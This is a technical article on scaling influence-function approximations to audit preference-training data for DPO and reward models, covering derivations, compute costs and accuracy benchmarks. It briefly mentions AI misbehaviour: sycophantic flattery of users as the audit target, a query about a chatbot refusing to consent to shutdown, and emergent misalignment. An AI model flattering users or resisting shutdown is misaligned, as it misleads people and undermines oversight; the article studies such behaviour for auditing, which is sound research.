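# Scaling influence approximations to millions of preference comparisons

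## Preference pairs, influence scores and the cost of exact calculation

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or slightly less. The technique comes from robust statistics, where researchers in the 1970s used it to find data points that distort a fitted model. Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Deleting an example and retraining gives the true effect of that example, but doing this for all N examples in a dataset takes N more training runs. An influence function estimates all N effects from gradients at the trained model, without retraining.

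After pretraining, developers shape a language model's behaviour with preference data, which consists of many judgements, by people or other models, about which of two responses is better. If the finished model flatters its users, scoring every judgement by its influence is one way to find those that caused this. This is difficult because production datasets can hold millions of judgements and the models have billions of parameters.

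### Two losses with one form

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label that marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks whether that's right. One response is "Yes, well spotted! It's the only human structure you can see from there." The other is "No, the wall is far too narrow to see from that distance." If a hurried labeller picks the agreeable answer, the dataset will contain a pair whose chosen response is flattering and false, and training on it will nudge the model towards more such responses. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for errors of this kind, along with labellers' habit of preferring long answers whatever their quality.

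Developers commonly train on such pairs in one of two ways. They can fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring responses. Or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. If two items have scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that the first beats the second is σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function.

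Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. For a reward model r, the margin is the difference in score:

m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

For DPO there is no r to read off. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got round this by working backwards. If a language model π is the best possible answer to some reward function, subject to a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model π₀, then that reward must equal β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Both responses share the prompt, so the awkward extra term cancels in the difference:

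m = β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))

Either way, the loss on a single pair is

ℓ = −log σ(m)

and training minimises its average over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats DPO as maximum likelihood under the same logistic model. One derivation therefore covers both.

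The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). By the chain rule, the per-pair gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

∇ℓ = −σ(−m) ∇m

This is a number between 0 and 1 multiplying a direction. The number depends only on how well the model already fits the pair:

| Margin m | Modelled probability of the label, σ(m) | Loss | Weight σ(−m) |
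|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair that the model gets badly wrong pulls on the parameters about 130 times harder than one it fits comfortably, for the same ∇m. Rafailov and colleagues found that the weighting matters in practice: without it, DPO can make the language model degenerate. For an audit it has an awkward side. Early in training, the Great Wall pair may have a large gradient. If the model then memorises it, the margin grows and the gradient nearly vanishes, although the pair has by then done its work. (The loss also curves less at large margins, which offsets part of this once the Hessian enters the formula.)

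The direction, ∇m, is the difference between the two responses' gradients. For a reward model, ∇m = ∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻). For DPO, ∇m = β(∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)), because the reference model is frozen and affects only the value of m, not its gradient. Each pair therefore requires forward and backward passes over two sequences, compared with one in ordinary language modelling, but still yields a single vector to store. Any component the two gradients share cancels, so two nearly identical responses give a small ∇m whichever one the labeller picked.

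Some datasets require slightly less computation. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* describes a common recipe that generates several responses to each prompt and labels every pair of them. Four responses give six pairs. Since each ∇m is a difference of response gradients, a program can compute all six by processing four sequences, whereas a naive program would process twelve.

### The influence score

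Let J(θ) be the average loss over the N training pairs, and suppose the trained parameters θ minimise it. Now give pair i a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εℓᵢ(θ). At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ) = 0

Differentiate this with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The result is H·(dθ/dε) + ∇ℓᵢ = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. Hence dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. That tells us how the parameters would move, which is hard to interpret when there are billions of them. The practical step is to choose a query f, some differentiable number that expresses the behaviour under investigation, and apply the chain rule once more:

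influence of pair i on f = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ = σ(−m) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇m

Substituting the pairwise gradient into the first form gives the second, and the two minus signs cancel. A positive score means more weight on the pair would raise f. Multiplying the score by −1/N gives the estimated change in f from deleting the pair.

The query gradient ∇f is the direction in parameter space that raises f fastest, and f can be almost any measurable quantity. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the log-probability of a given completion after a given prompt, such as a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down. For flattery in a reward model, f could be the score of a sycophantic reply minus the score of an honest one, averaged over some test prompts. The gradient of an average is still one vector, so comparing a query with the training pairs takes no more computation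 when the query is built from a thousand test prompts than when it is built from one. Min and colleagues used the loss on a validation set chosen for the purpose. To find labellers who favour length, they assembled pairs in which the better response was the concise one.

The per-pair gradient ∇ℓᵢ gives the push that the pair exerts on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into a movement. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. In a two-parameter model where the loss has curvature 10 along one parameter and 0.1 along the other, a pair that pushes equally on both will move the second a hundred times further, because moving it has little effect on the losses of most other pairs.

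Many people drop the inverse Hessian because it is by far the most troublesome of the three factors. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces H with the identity matrix for DPO pairs. The score is then the product of the two pairs' weights and the inner product of their gradient differences, averaged over the validation pairs. Koh and Liang tested the effect of this omission in a case small enough to check. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images against a test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful, but many of the harmful images were in fact 7s that were unlike the test image by the model's measure. A preference audit that left out the inverse Hessian would mostly return pairs on the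 same topic as the query.

Sign conventions vary between papers and are worth checking before comparing two sets of scores. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign. Choe, Ahn and colleagues drop it in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), so a positive score marks a training example that lowers the test loss. Min and colleagues use a loss as their query, so a positive score marks a harmful pair.

### What the formula assumes

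The derivation assumes that the parameters are at a minimum of the training loss, that this loss is smooth with an invertible Hessian, and that the change in weight is small, because the formula extrapolates linearly from ε = 0. These conditions all hold for regularised logistic regression, and influence scores predict the effect of retraining well there. For neural networks, the first two conditions generally fail.

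Preference losses are convex in the margin, but the margin is a complicated nonlinear function of a network's parameters, so the losses need not be convex in the parameters, with respect to which the Hessian is computed. This weakens the suggestion in *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) that preference losses are safe for influence functions because they are convex. The paper's point about scope is more useful. In a pipeline with a reward model, the pairs affect the language model only through reinforcement learning, so Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju compute influence on the reward model instead. The resulting scores cover what the reward model rewards, but not how the language model then exploits those rewards. With DPO, the scores apply to the language model itself.

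How much do the broken assumptions matter? Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts:

- Networks have many minima, and retraining from scratch lands in a different one.
- Practitioners add damping, a small multiple of the identity, to make the curvature matrix invertible, and this has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.
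- Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so retraining partly measures the effect of training for longer.
- The straight-line extrapolation has an error of its own.
- So does the approximate solution of the linear system.

Across the tasks tested, the many minima, the damping and the early stopping accounted for most of the gap. For most networks, the extrapolation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller.

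Bae and colleagues conclude that the scores are fairly accurate estimates of what would happen if one example's weight changed while the model stayed close to its present parameters and outputs. The calculation replaces the Hessian H with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix that never has negative eigenvalues. These estimates are reasonable to use in an audit, but they give little information about what a model trained afresh without the pair would do. Only retraining experiments can measure the difference.

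The condition on small changes matters because auditors rarely want to remove just one pair in a million, which would be a tiny change in weight. If they add up the scores of the top ten thousand pairs, they are assuming that the pairs don't interact. The scores also apply to only one checkpoint, a saved state of the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) avoids comparing scores across checkpoints because each checkpoint's scores describe a different local problem.

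### The gradient of a linear layer

Most of a transformer's parameters sit in linear layers, and the gradients of these layers have a structure that every later shortcut exploits. A linear layer multiplies each token's input vector aₜ by a weight matrix W to give an output vector zₜ = Waₜ. Let gₜ be the gradient of the loss with respect to zₜ, which backpropagation computes in any case. Changing the single weight Wᵢⱼ changes the i-th output at token t by an amount proportional to the j-th input at that token. Summing the effect over tokens gives ∂ℓ/∂Wᵢⱼ = Σₜ gₜ,ᵢ aₜ,ⱼ, or for the whole matrix

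∇ℓ with respect to W = Σₜ gₜ aₜᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a full matrix built from two vectors. For a preference pair, the sum runs over the tokens of both sequences. The gₜ already include the weight σ(−m) and the opposite signs of the chosen and rejected responses, because backpropagation starts from the pairwise loss.

Ordinary training loses this structure because the software sums over all the examples in a batch in the same matrix multiplication that sums over tokens, and keeps only the total. Recovering the individual gradients requires recording aₜ and gₜ before that multiplication. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) does this with small functions attached to each layer, which record aₜ during the normal forward pass and gₜ during the backward pass. The reconstructed gradients matched separately computed ones with a cosine similarity of 1.000000.

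Storing the two sets of vectors instead of the matrix loses no information, but it saves space only when the pair has few enough tokens. For a layer with Nᵢ inputs and Nₒ outputs, T tokens need T(Nᵢ + Nₒ) numbers in this factored form, while the matrix needs NᵢNₒ (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *dattri-LLM*). In a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, typical of a 7-billion-parameter model, the matrix has 16.8 million entries. A pair with 1,000 tokens across its two sequences needs 8.2 million numbers in factored form, about half as many. Beyond 2,048 tokens, the factored form is larger than the matrix.

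The factors also allow an exact comparison of two gradients without building either matrix:

inner product = Σₜ Σₛ (aₜ · a′ₛ)(gₜ · g′ₛ)

where the primes mark the second example. This saves memory at the price of arithmetic, since it compares every token of one example with every token of the other. For two pairs of 1,000 tokens and the layer above, it takes nearly 500 times as many multiplications as comparing two matrices that are already built. Liu and colleagues therefore have their software estimate both costs for each layer and operation and take the cheaper route. The larger savings come from approximating the factors, which is where accuracy starts to suffer.

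### Three separate costs

Suppose a developer wants exact influence scores for a million preference pairs and a model with 7 billion parameters. The calculation is demanding for three reasons, and a technique that removes one of them generally leaves the other two.

Computing the per-pair gradients takes a forward and a backward pass over every pair. Choe and colleagues equate this with about one epoch of training, and note that one epoch on pretraining data often costs more than a million dollars. Preference datasets are far smaller. A million pairs of 1,000 tokens each total a billion tokens, while pretraining corpora can contain trillions, and the extra epoch takes roughly as much compute as one more round of fine-tuning.

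Naive programs run much more slowly than this arithmetic implies. Zhang and colleagues needed about six hours on one H100 GPU to compute gradients and influence scores for 5,000 pairs on a model of only 1 billion parameters, or 4.35 seconds a pair. A plain forward pass over the same pairs took two and a half minutes. Since a backward pass needs about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, the calculation itself should have taken under eight minutes. The rest of the time was presumably overhead from handling pairs one at a time and moving full-length vectors around. At 4.35 seconds a pair, a million pairs would occupy the GPU for 50 days.

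Inverting the exact curvature matrix, the Hessian, is infeasible. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill 98 exabytes at 16 bits each. The number of operations needed to invert it grows as the cube of the parameter count, which here gives about 3.4 × 10²⁹. Ten thousand GPUs, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 2,700 years.

Influence scores can be calculated without computing the full inverse Hessian. Because the Hessian H is symmetric, one can compute the vector H⁻¹∇f once for each query and then take its inner product with every per-pair gradient. The curvature computation then grows with the number of queries and is no larger for a million pairs than for a thousand. Iterative methods can find this vector without constructing H, but they are still slow. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence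 Functions*, the usual algorithm often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

The gradients also have to be stored. One gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so at 16 bits (2 bytes) per entry it occupies 14 GB, the same as the model. A million gradients occupy 14 petabytes. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) treat storage as a separate bottleneck that remains after the curvature problem has a workable approximation.

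The comparison itself takes little computation. A million inner products of this length amount to 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, which one of those GPUs could in principle finish in 35 seconds. But reading the 14 petabytes of stored gradients at 10 GB a second takes 16 days, and each new batch of queries requires another full read. Reading a single gradient at that speed takes 1.4 seconds, while recomputing it takes about a tenth of a second if the GPU runs efficiently, so an uncompressed store isn't worth having even for someone who can afford the disks. To fit all million gradients on one 8-terabyte drive, each would have to shrink from 14 GB to 8 MB, a factor of 1,750.

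## What makes an attribution score accurate

Compressing every gradient by a factor of 1,750 is bound to change the influence scores. How much that matters depends on how accurate the scores were before compression, meaning how well they predicted the effect of altering the training data and retraining. Researchers test this in several ways, and a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

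### Retraining without one example

The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining. A model is trained without pair i, giving parameters θ₋ᵢ, and the true effect of deleting the pair, f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ), is compared with the predicted effect.

One pair in a million barely changes f, whereas a different random initialisation or batch order can change it a lot. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin et al., 2024) compared several attribution methods with retraining while varying how much data was removed. Every method's correlation with the retraining results dropped sharply when only one example was removed. Since all the methods showed this drop, it probably reflects noise in the retrained models more than a fault in the methods.

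Trajectory-specific leave-one-out removes that noise by repeating the training run with the same initial weights and the same batches in the same order, but omitting the pair from one update. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, use the resulting change in f as their ground truth. That change measures the effect of one exposure to the pair in one run. If training passes over the data three times, the pair still contributes to the other two updates. A developer who plans to delete the pair entirely and retrain from scratch needs a different measure.

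### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once produces a change large enough to measure. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses this:

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Retrain without each subset and record the change in f.
3. For each subset, add up the predicted effects of removing its members.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between predicted and actual changes. Average it over the queries.

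Take six preference pairs, A to F, and let f be a reward model's preference for flattery. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) An attribution method predicts that deleting A would change f by −5, B by −3, C by −1, D by 0, E by +2 and F by +4. Someone then retrains five times, leaving out two pairs each time:

| Pairs removed | Predicted change | Predicted rank | Actual change | Actual rank |
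|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −8 | 1 | −5 | 2 |
| A, E | −3 | 2 | −6 | 1 |
| C, D | −1 | 3 | +1 | 4 |
| B, F | +1 | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| E, F | +6 | 5 | +3 | 5 |

Four ranks are off by one, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the LDS is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. That is high, even though two of the five predictions have the wrong sign. The LDS also doesn't measure scale, so multiplying all six scores by a thousand would leave it unchanged. This matters in practice. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) had to rescale the predictions of two established methods before plotting them because the predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.

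The LDS reported in two papers can also come from different experiments. In their main comparison, Bae and colleagues keep a random half of the data and average over 5 to 100 retrainings per subset, so their LDS measures how well a method predicts the average model. Ilyas and Engstrom remove between 1% and 20% of the data and fix every source of randomness, so their LDS measures how well a method predicts what one particular run would have produced without that data. An auditor asking why the current model flatters people needs Ilyas and Engstrom's measure, while one deciding what to delete before the next training run needs something closer to Bae and colleagues' measure.

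The LDS tests only sums of scores, but it also carries information about individual scores. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the subsets are random and of equal size, the correlation between two sets of sums equals the ordinary correlation between the two lists of scores. So if exact influence scores predict retraining almost perfectly, another method's LDS is roughly the correlation between its scores and the exact ones.

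The ranking of algorithms can depend on how closeness to the exact scores is measured. On an image classifier with 500 queries, one of Chen and colleagues' algorithms recovered the full table of exact scores with a relative error of 0.16 but had an LDS of 0.34. Another had a larger error, 0.78, but a better LDS, 0.45. A few queries with very large scores dominate the overall error, whereas the LDS counts every query equally. An audit that covers both flattery and refusals, for example, should therefore report accuracy separately for each.

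### Testing the top of the ranking

An auditor reads only the top few hundred or few thousand pairs, so a test on random subsets may miss what matters most. Three other tests focus on these top pairs.

A tail-patch test trains the finished model for one more step on a highly ranked example and measures how much the model's output on the query changes. It takes little compute, so it can be used on models that are too large to retrain. But it measures the example's effect on the finished model, which for preference pairs can differ greatly from its effect during training. For example, another step on a pair the model has already memorised does very little, even if that pair had a large effect earlier. The test also misses influential pairs that the attribution method ranked low.

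Another test measures how well a method recovers planted label errors. Researchers flip the labels on a known fraction of the pairs, train the model, and count how many flipped pairs the method ranks near the top. The result is easy to interpret, but a method can do well without estimating influence at all. Flipped pairs often have negative margins and hence high losses, so sorting by loss would find many of them. Bae and colleagues call the connection between such tasks and counterfactual prediction unclear, and note that improving one need not improve the other.

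The most direct test for an audit is to remove the top-ranked data, retrain and see whether the behaviour changes. For 100 test examples that a classifier got right, Bae and colleagues deleted the training examples that most supported each answer and counted how many answers flipped. Their own method, SOURCE, came first on this test for the CIFAR-10 image dataset, although it didn't have the best LDS there.

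How accurate an attribution score looks in a removal test depends on the baseline. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on biosecurity text, then retrained it without the 10% of tokens that scored as most influential on a biosecurity test. The loss on that test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. The effect is about 21 times larger, but random removal is a weak baseline that a keyword search might also have beaten. Removal tests on preference data, some with stronger baselines, come later.

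### MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar compared

Quirke and colleagues used Bergson, an open-source library of attribution methods, to compare four methods on the same task. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text from the WikiText dataset. They scored the training data against 50 test items and retrained the model 400 times on altered data.

| Method | Part of the training run used | LDS | Pearson correlation |
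|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every update | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| EK-FAC | Final checkpoint | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
| TrackStar | Final checkpoint, compressed gradients | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

MAGIC computes the exact derivative of f with respect to the weight of each training example, through the entire training run. It starts from the gradient of f at the final parameters and works backwards. For each update, it loads the model, optimizer state and batch from that update, calculates how f would have changed if each example in the batch had counted slightly more, and passes the gradient back to the previous update. An example's score is the sum of its contributions over all updates. Keeping every intermediate state would take too much storage, so MAGIC saves a few and recomputes the others.

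The remaining error comes from extrapolating linearly from a tiny change in an example's weight to its deletion. This error seems to be small for fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.995 for exact scores on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 examples, with either 1% or 5% of the data removed. For an image classifier trained from scratch, the LDS was 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5%.

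MAGIC has two drawbacks. It requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, and many standard recipes don't. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand usually fix this, but the data used in those steps then receive no scores. The larger drawback is that each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so an audit of 20 behaviours, with one query each, would take the equivalent of 60 to 100 training runs. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this by running MAGIC on well-chosen mixtures of queries and reconstructing the individual scores. With 100 backward passes for 500 queries, the LDS on their language model fell from 0.995 to 0.55.

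SOURCE approximates the same calculation from a handful of checkpoints. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Consider a direction in parameter space with curvature c, in a segment of K steps at learning rate η. An influence function multiplies the example's gradient along that direction by 1/c, as if training had run to the minimum. SOURCE multiplies it by

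(1 − e^(−ηKc)) / c

When ηK is 10, both formulas give 0.1 for a curvature c of 10. For a c of 0.001, the influence function gives 1,000 and SOURCE gives about 10, because a finite number of steps can't move the parameters far along a nearly flat direction. Damping has almost the same effect, since adding 0.1, which is 1/(ηK), to the curvature gives 1/0.101, or about 9.9. A damped influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with one segment, and the derivation gives a value for the damping that practitioners otherwise tune by hand. With several segments, SOURCE also multiplies an early example's effect by e^(−ηKc) for each later segment, because later training overwrites that effect in sharply curved directions.

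EK-FAC is an ordinary influence function computed at the final checkpoint, using full-length gradients and a structured approximation of the curvature matrix. TrackStar also uses only the final checkpoint, but compresses each gradient by random projection to 1,024 numbers per network module.

Moving from MAGIC to EK-FAC lowers the LDS by 0.73, and moving from EK-FAC to TrackStar lowers it by another 0.07. The first step accounts for about nine tenths of the total loss and involves no gradient compression. EK-FAC loses accuracy in that step both because it works from one checkpoint and because it approximates the curvature. Compression isn't the only cause of the 0.07 drop, because TrackStar also approximates the curvature differently and normalises the gradients. SOURCE uses several checkpoints with a curvature approximation similar to EK-FAC's, and its LDS is only 0.13 higher than EK-FAC's.

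To see roughly what an LDS of 0.26 means for an audit, suppose the estimated and exact scores of a million pairs jointly followed a bell curve with that correlation. About 450 of the 10,000 pairs with the highest estimated scores would also be among the 10,000 with the highest exact scores, compared with 100 if the pairs were picked at random. Real influence scores can be far more uneven than a bell curve, and a few extreme pairs may be much easier to find than this suggests.

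The comparison also somewhat disadvantages single-checkpoint methods because it follows Ilyas and Engstrom's set-up, in which a method must predict the quirks of one training run. Some of what EK-FAC misses would change with the random seed, so predicting it wouldn't help a developer who is about to retrain. Influence functions improved considerably when Bae and colleagues averaged scores over ten separately trained models. But on a larger model, Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA adapters, Ilyas and Engstrom measured an LDS of 0.97 for MAGIC, while EK-FAC and another gradient-based method did no better than guessing.

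### Early stopping and AdamW

Preference training typically lasts for only a few passes over the data, often too few to reach the minimum that the influence formula assumes, and some of the labels are wrong. Bae and colleagues tested similar conditions on a small scale by corrupting 30% of the training targets and stopping after three epochs. Influence functions did worse there than TracIn, a simpler method that adds up gradient inner products over several checkpoints and ignores curvature. Influence functions had done better than TracIn on models trained close to convergence. SOURCE did best in both cases.

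Methods that follow the training trajectory don't require the model to have converged, but most of them assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Under SGD, removing a pair from a batch shifts the parameters by the learning rate times that pair's share of the gradient, and one can track this shift through later updates. Developers nearly always use AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, separately for each parameter. Removing a pair changes both averages, which alters later updates even when their batches don't include the pair.

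Deng and colleagues derived a version of the calculation, AdamW-influence, that tracks the change through the parameters and both averages. They compared it with the SGD formula on models trained with AdamW, using trajectory-specific leave-one-out as the truth:

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
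| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The numbers are Spearman correlations over individual examples, so they aren't comparable with the LDS figures above. In these four rows, using the wrong optimizer roughly halves the correlation. Even the correct formula has some error, which grows with the learning rate and with the number of updates after the example appears, because each update adds a little error to the straight-line extrapolation. Scores for pairs near the end of a run are therefore more reliable than scores for pairs near the beginning. The low learning rates common in DPO should help, but Llama at 6 × 10⁻⁶ scored far below GPT-2 at a higher rate, though the two experiments differ in their data as well as in model size. The largest model Deng and colleagues tested was this 1-billion-parameter Llama.

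Liu and colleagues have since added AdamW-influence to their dattri-LLM library. Developers can use it if they still have the checkpoints and the record of batches, but not if they have only the final weights. EK-FAC does not account for the optimizer. The experiment compared only trajectory methods, so it is unknown how much of EK-FAC's shortfall comes from AdamW.

### Reward scores, log-probabilities and behaviour

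Every accuracy figure refers to a particular f, and preference data has at least three candidates. For a reward model, f is the score of a response. For a DPO model, it is the log-probability of a response. For a language model trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model, f is what the auditor cares about most directly, such as how often the model flatters people in conversation. (In reinforcement learning, the language model is called the policy.)

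With DPO, the pairs train the language model itself, so the second kind of f is close to a measure of behaviour. But the log-probability of one flattering reply does not measure how often the model flatters, since it might flatter in other words. To address this, Quirke and colleagues sample several responses to each prompt, have another model rate how flattering they are, and weight each response's log-probability gradient by how far its rating is above or below the group's average. This gives a query gradient for the rated behaviour as a whole. An earlier project used this method to trace emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. Filtering out the highest-scoring data reduced the misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, a purpose-built classifier of harmful text and a far more demanding comparison than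 random deletion.

Reinforcement learning puts a whole second training process between the pairs and the behaviour. Even in the ideal case the link is indirect. The best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β), with the same reference model π₀ and penalty strength β as in DPO. If removing a pair changes the reward function slightly, then to first order

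change in log π(y|x) = (1/β) × [change in r(x, y) − average change in r over the policy's own responses]

An influence score on the reward model estimates the first term in the brackets. If deleting a pair lowers the reward of a flattering reply by 0.1, but also lowers the reward of everything else the policy might write by 0.1, the policy doesn't change. The second term depends on responses that the policy generates during training, many of which may look nothing like the auditor's test responses. Dividing by β also magnifies errors. With β at 0.05, an error of 0.1 in the predicted reward becomes an error of 2 in the log-probability, or a factor of about seven in the probability. In practice, reinforcement learning also stops well short of the ideal policy, at a point that depends on the learning rate, random samples and stopping time.

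In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li and colleagues narrowed the gap somewhat by building their reward-model queries from the language model's actual responses, pairing those from before the training stage with those from after it. The resulting scores estimate which preference pairs made the reward model favour the responses the policy ended up giving. But the method holds those responses fixed, and a policy trained against a different reward model would have given different ones. Their reward model also ranked only 69% of held-out pairs correctly, so even a perfect attribution would be explaining the output of a rather noisy model.

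In Li and colleagues' dataset, the chosen responses were less toxic on average than the rejected ones, at 0.13 against 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the pairs should teach a reward model to prefer less toxic text. Yet the finished language models were about as toxic as before. Li and colleagues explain that the earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate the chosen responses, some of which were toxic, and this offset the later improvement. An audit of the reward model alone could not have detected this effect.

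The researchers checked their influence scores against overall trends in behaviour and their own judgement of selected examples, without retraining. Computing a linear datamodeling score (LDS) for the policy would require training a new reward model and repeating the reinforcement learning for each of several hundred subsets of the training data.

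## Kronecker-factored approximations of the Hessian

EK-FAC, the more accurate of the two final-checkpoint methods in Quirke and colleagues' comparison, replaces the Hessian with a matrix that a computer can store and invert. A new query then takes about a second of computation on a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas the usual iterative solver takes thousands of steps. Martens and Grosse developed K-FAC in 2015 to speed up training, and George and colleagues added the eigenvalue correction (the E) in 2018. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* was the first work to use EK-FAC for influence scores, on models of up to 52 billion parameters. It dealt with next-token prediction, so auditing preference pairs first requires working out the curvature of a different loss.

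### The curvature of one preference pair

The gradient of the pairwise loss is −σ(−m)∇m. Differentiating again with the product rule gives

∇²ℓ = σ(m)σ(−m) ∇m∇mᵀ − σ(−m) ∇²m

The first term comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the margin, and the second from the curvature of the margin as a function of the parameters. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first term, which is equivalent to assuming that the margin is linear in the parameters near their current values. The curvature along any direction v is then σ(m)σ(−m)(∇m·v)², which can't be negative.

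Each pair's term has rank one, so it adds curvature only along ∇m. A million pairs therefore add curvature in at most a million directions, while a model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion. Damping alone determines the inverse in the remaining directions.

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) points out that the second term vanishes when a model fits every training example almost perfectly, because the slope of the loss goes to zero. For preference pairs, this is a weaker reason to drop the term, since the first term vanishes too. At a margin of 5, the two weights are 0.0066 and 0.0067. However, the terms in ∇²m can have either sign, so they may partly cancel over many pairs.

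Programs for language models usually linearise the logits, the raw scores that the network gives to each possible next token. The DPO loss isn't convex in the logits, because the rejected response's log-probability enters with a reversed sign, so the resulting matrix could have negative eigenvalues. Linearising the margin instead avoids this.

The Fisher information matrix offers another route to the same result. It is the average outer product of the gradient with itself when the labels come from the model's own predictions. For a pair, the model predicts the recorded label with probability σ(m), which gives the gradient −σ(−m)∇m. It predicts the opposite label with probability σ(−m), which gives σ(m)∇m. The average weight on ∇m∇mᵀ is

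σ(m)·σ(−m)² + σ(−m)·σ(m)² = σ(m)σ(−m)

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the general proof for classifiers. Next-token prediction has tens of thousands of possible labels, so programs estimate the average by drawing a random token at each position. A preference pair has only two possible labels, so the formula above is exact and needs no sampling. A program left in next-token mode would compute the curvature of the next-token loss instead of the preference loss.

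### Why the recorded labels give the wrong weights

A tempting shortcut is to take the outer products of the training gradients themselves, since an audit computes these anyway. Statisticians call the result the empirical Fisher. For preference pairs its weight is σ(−m)²:

| Margin m | Gauss–Newton weight σ(m)σ(−m) | Empirical Fisher weight σ(−m)² |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.776 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
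| 2 | 0.105 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.00004 |

The Gauss–Newton weight is the same at margins of 2 and −2 because it doesn't depend on which response the labeller picked. The empirical Fisher weight is 55 times larger at −2 than at 2.

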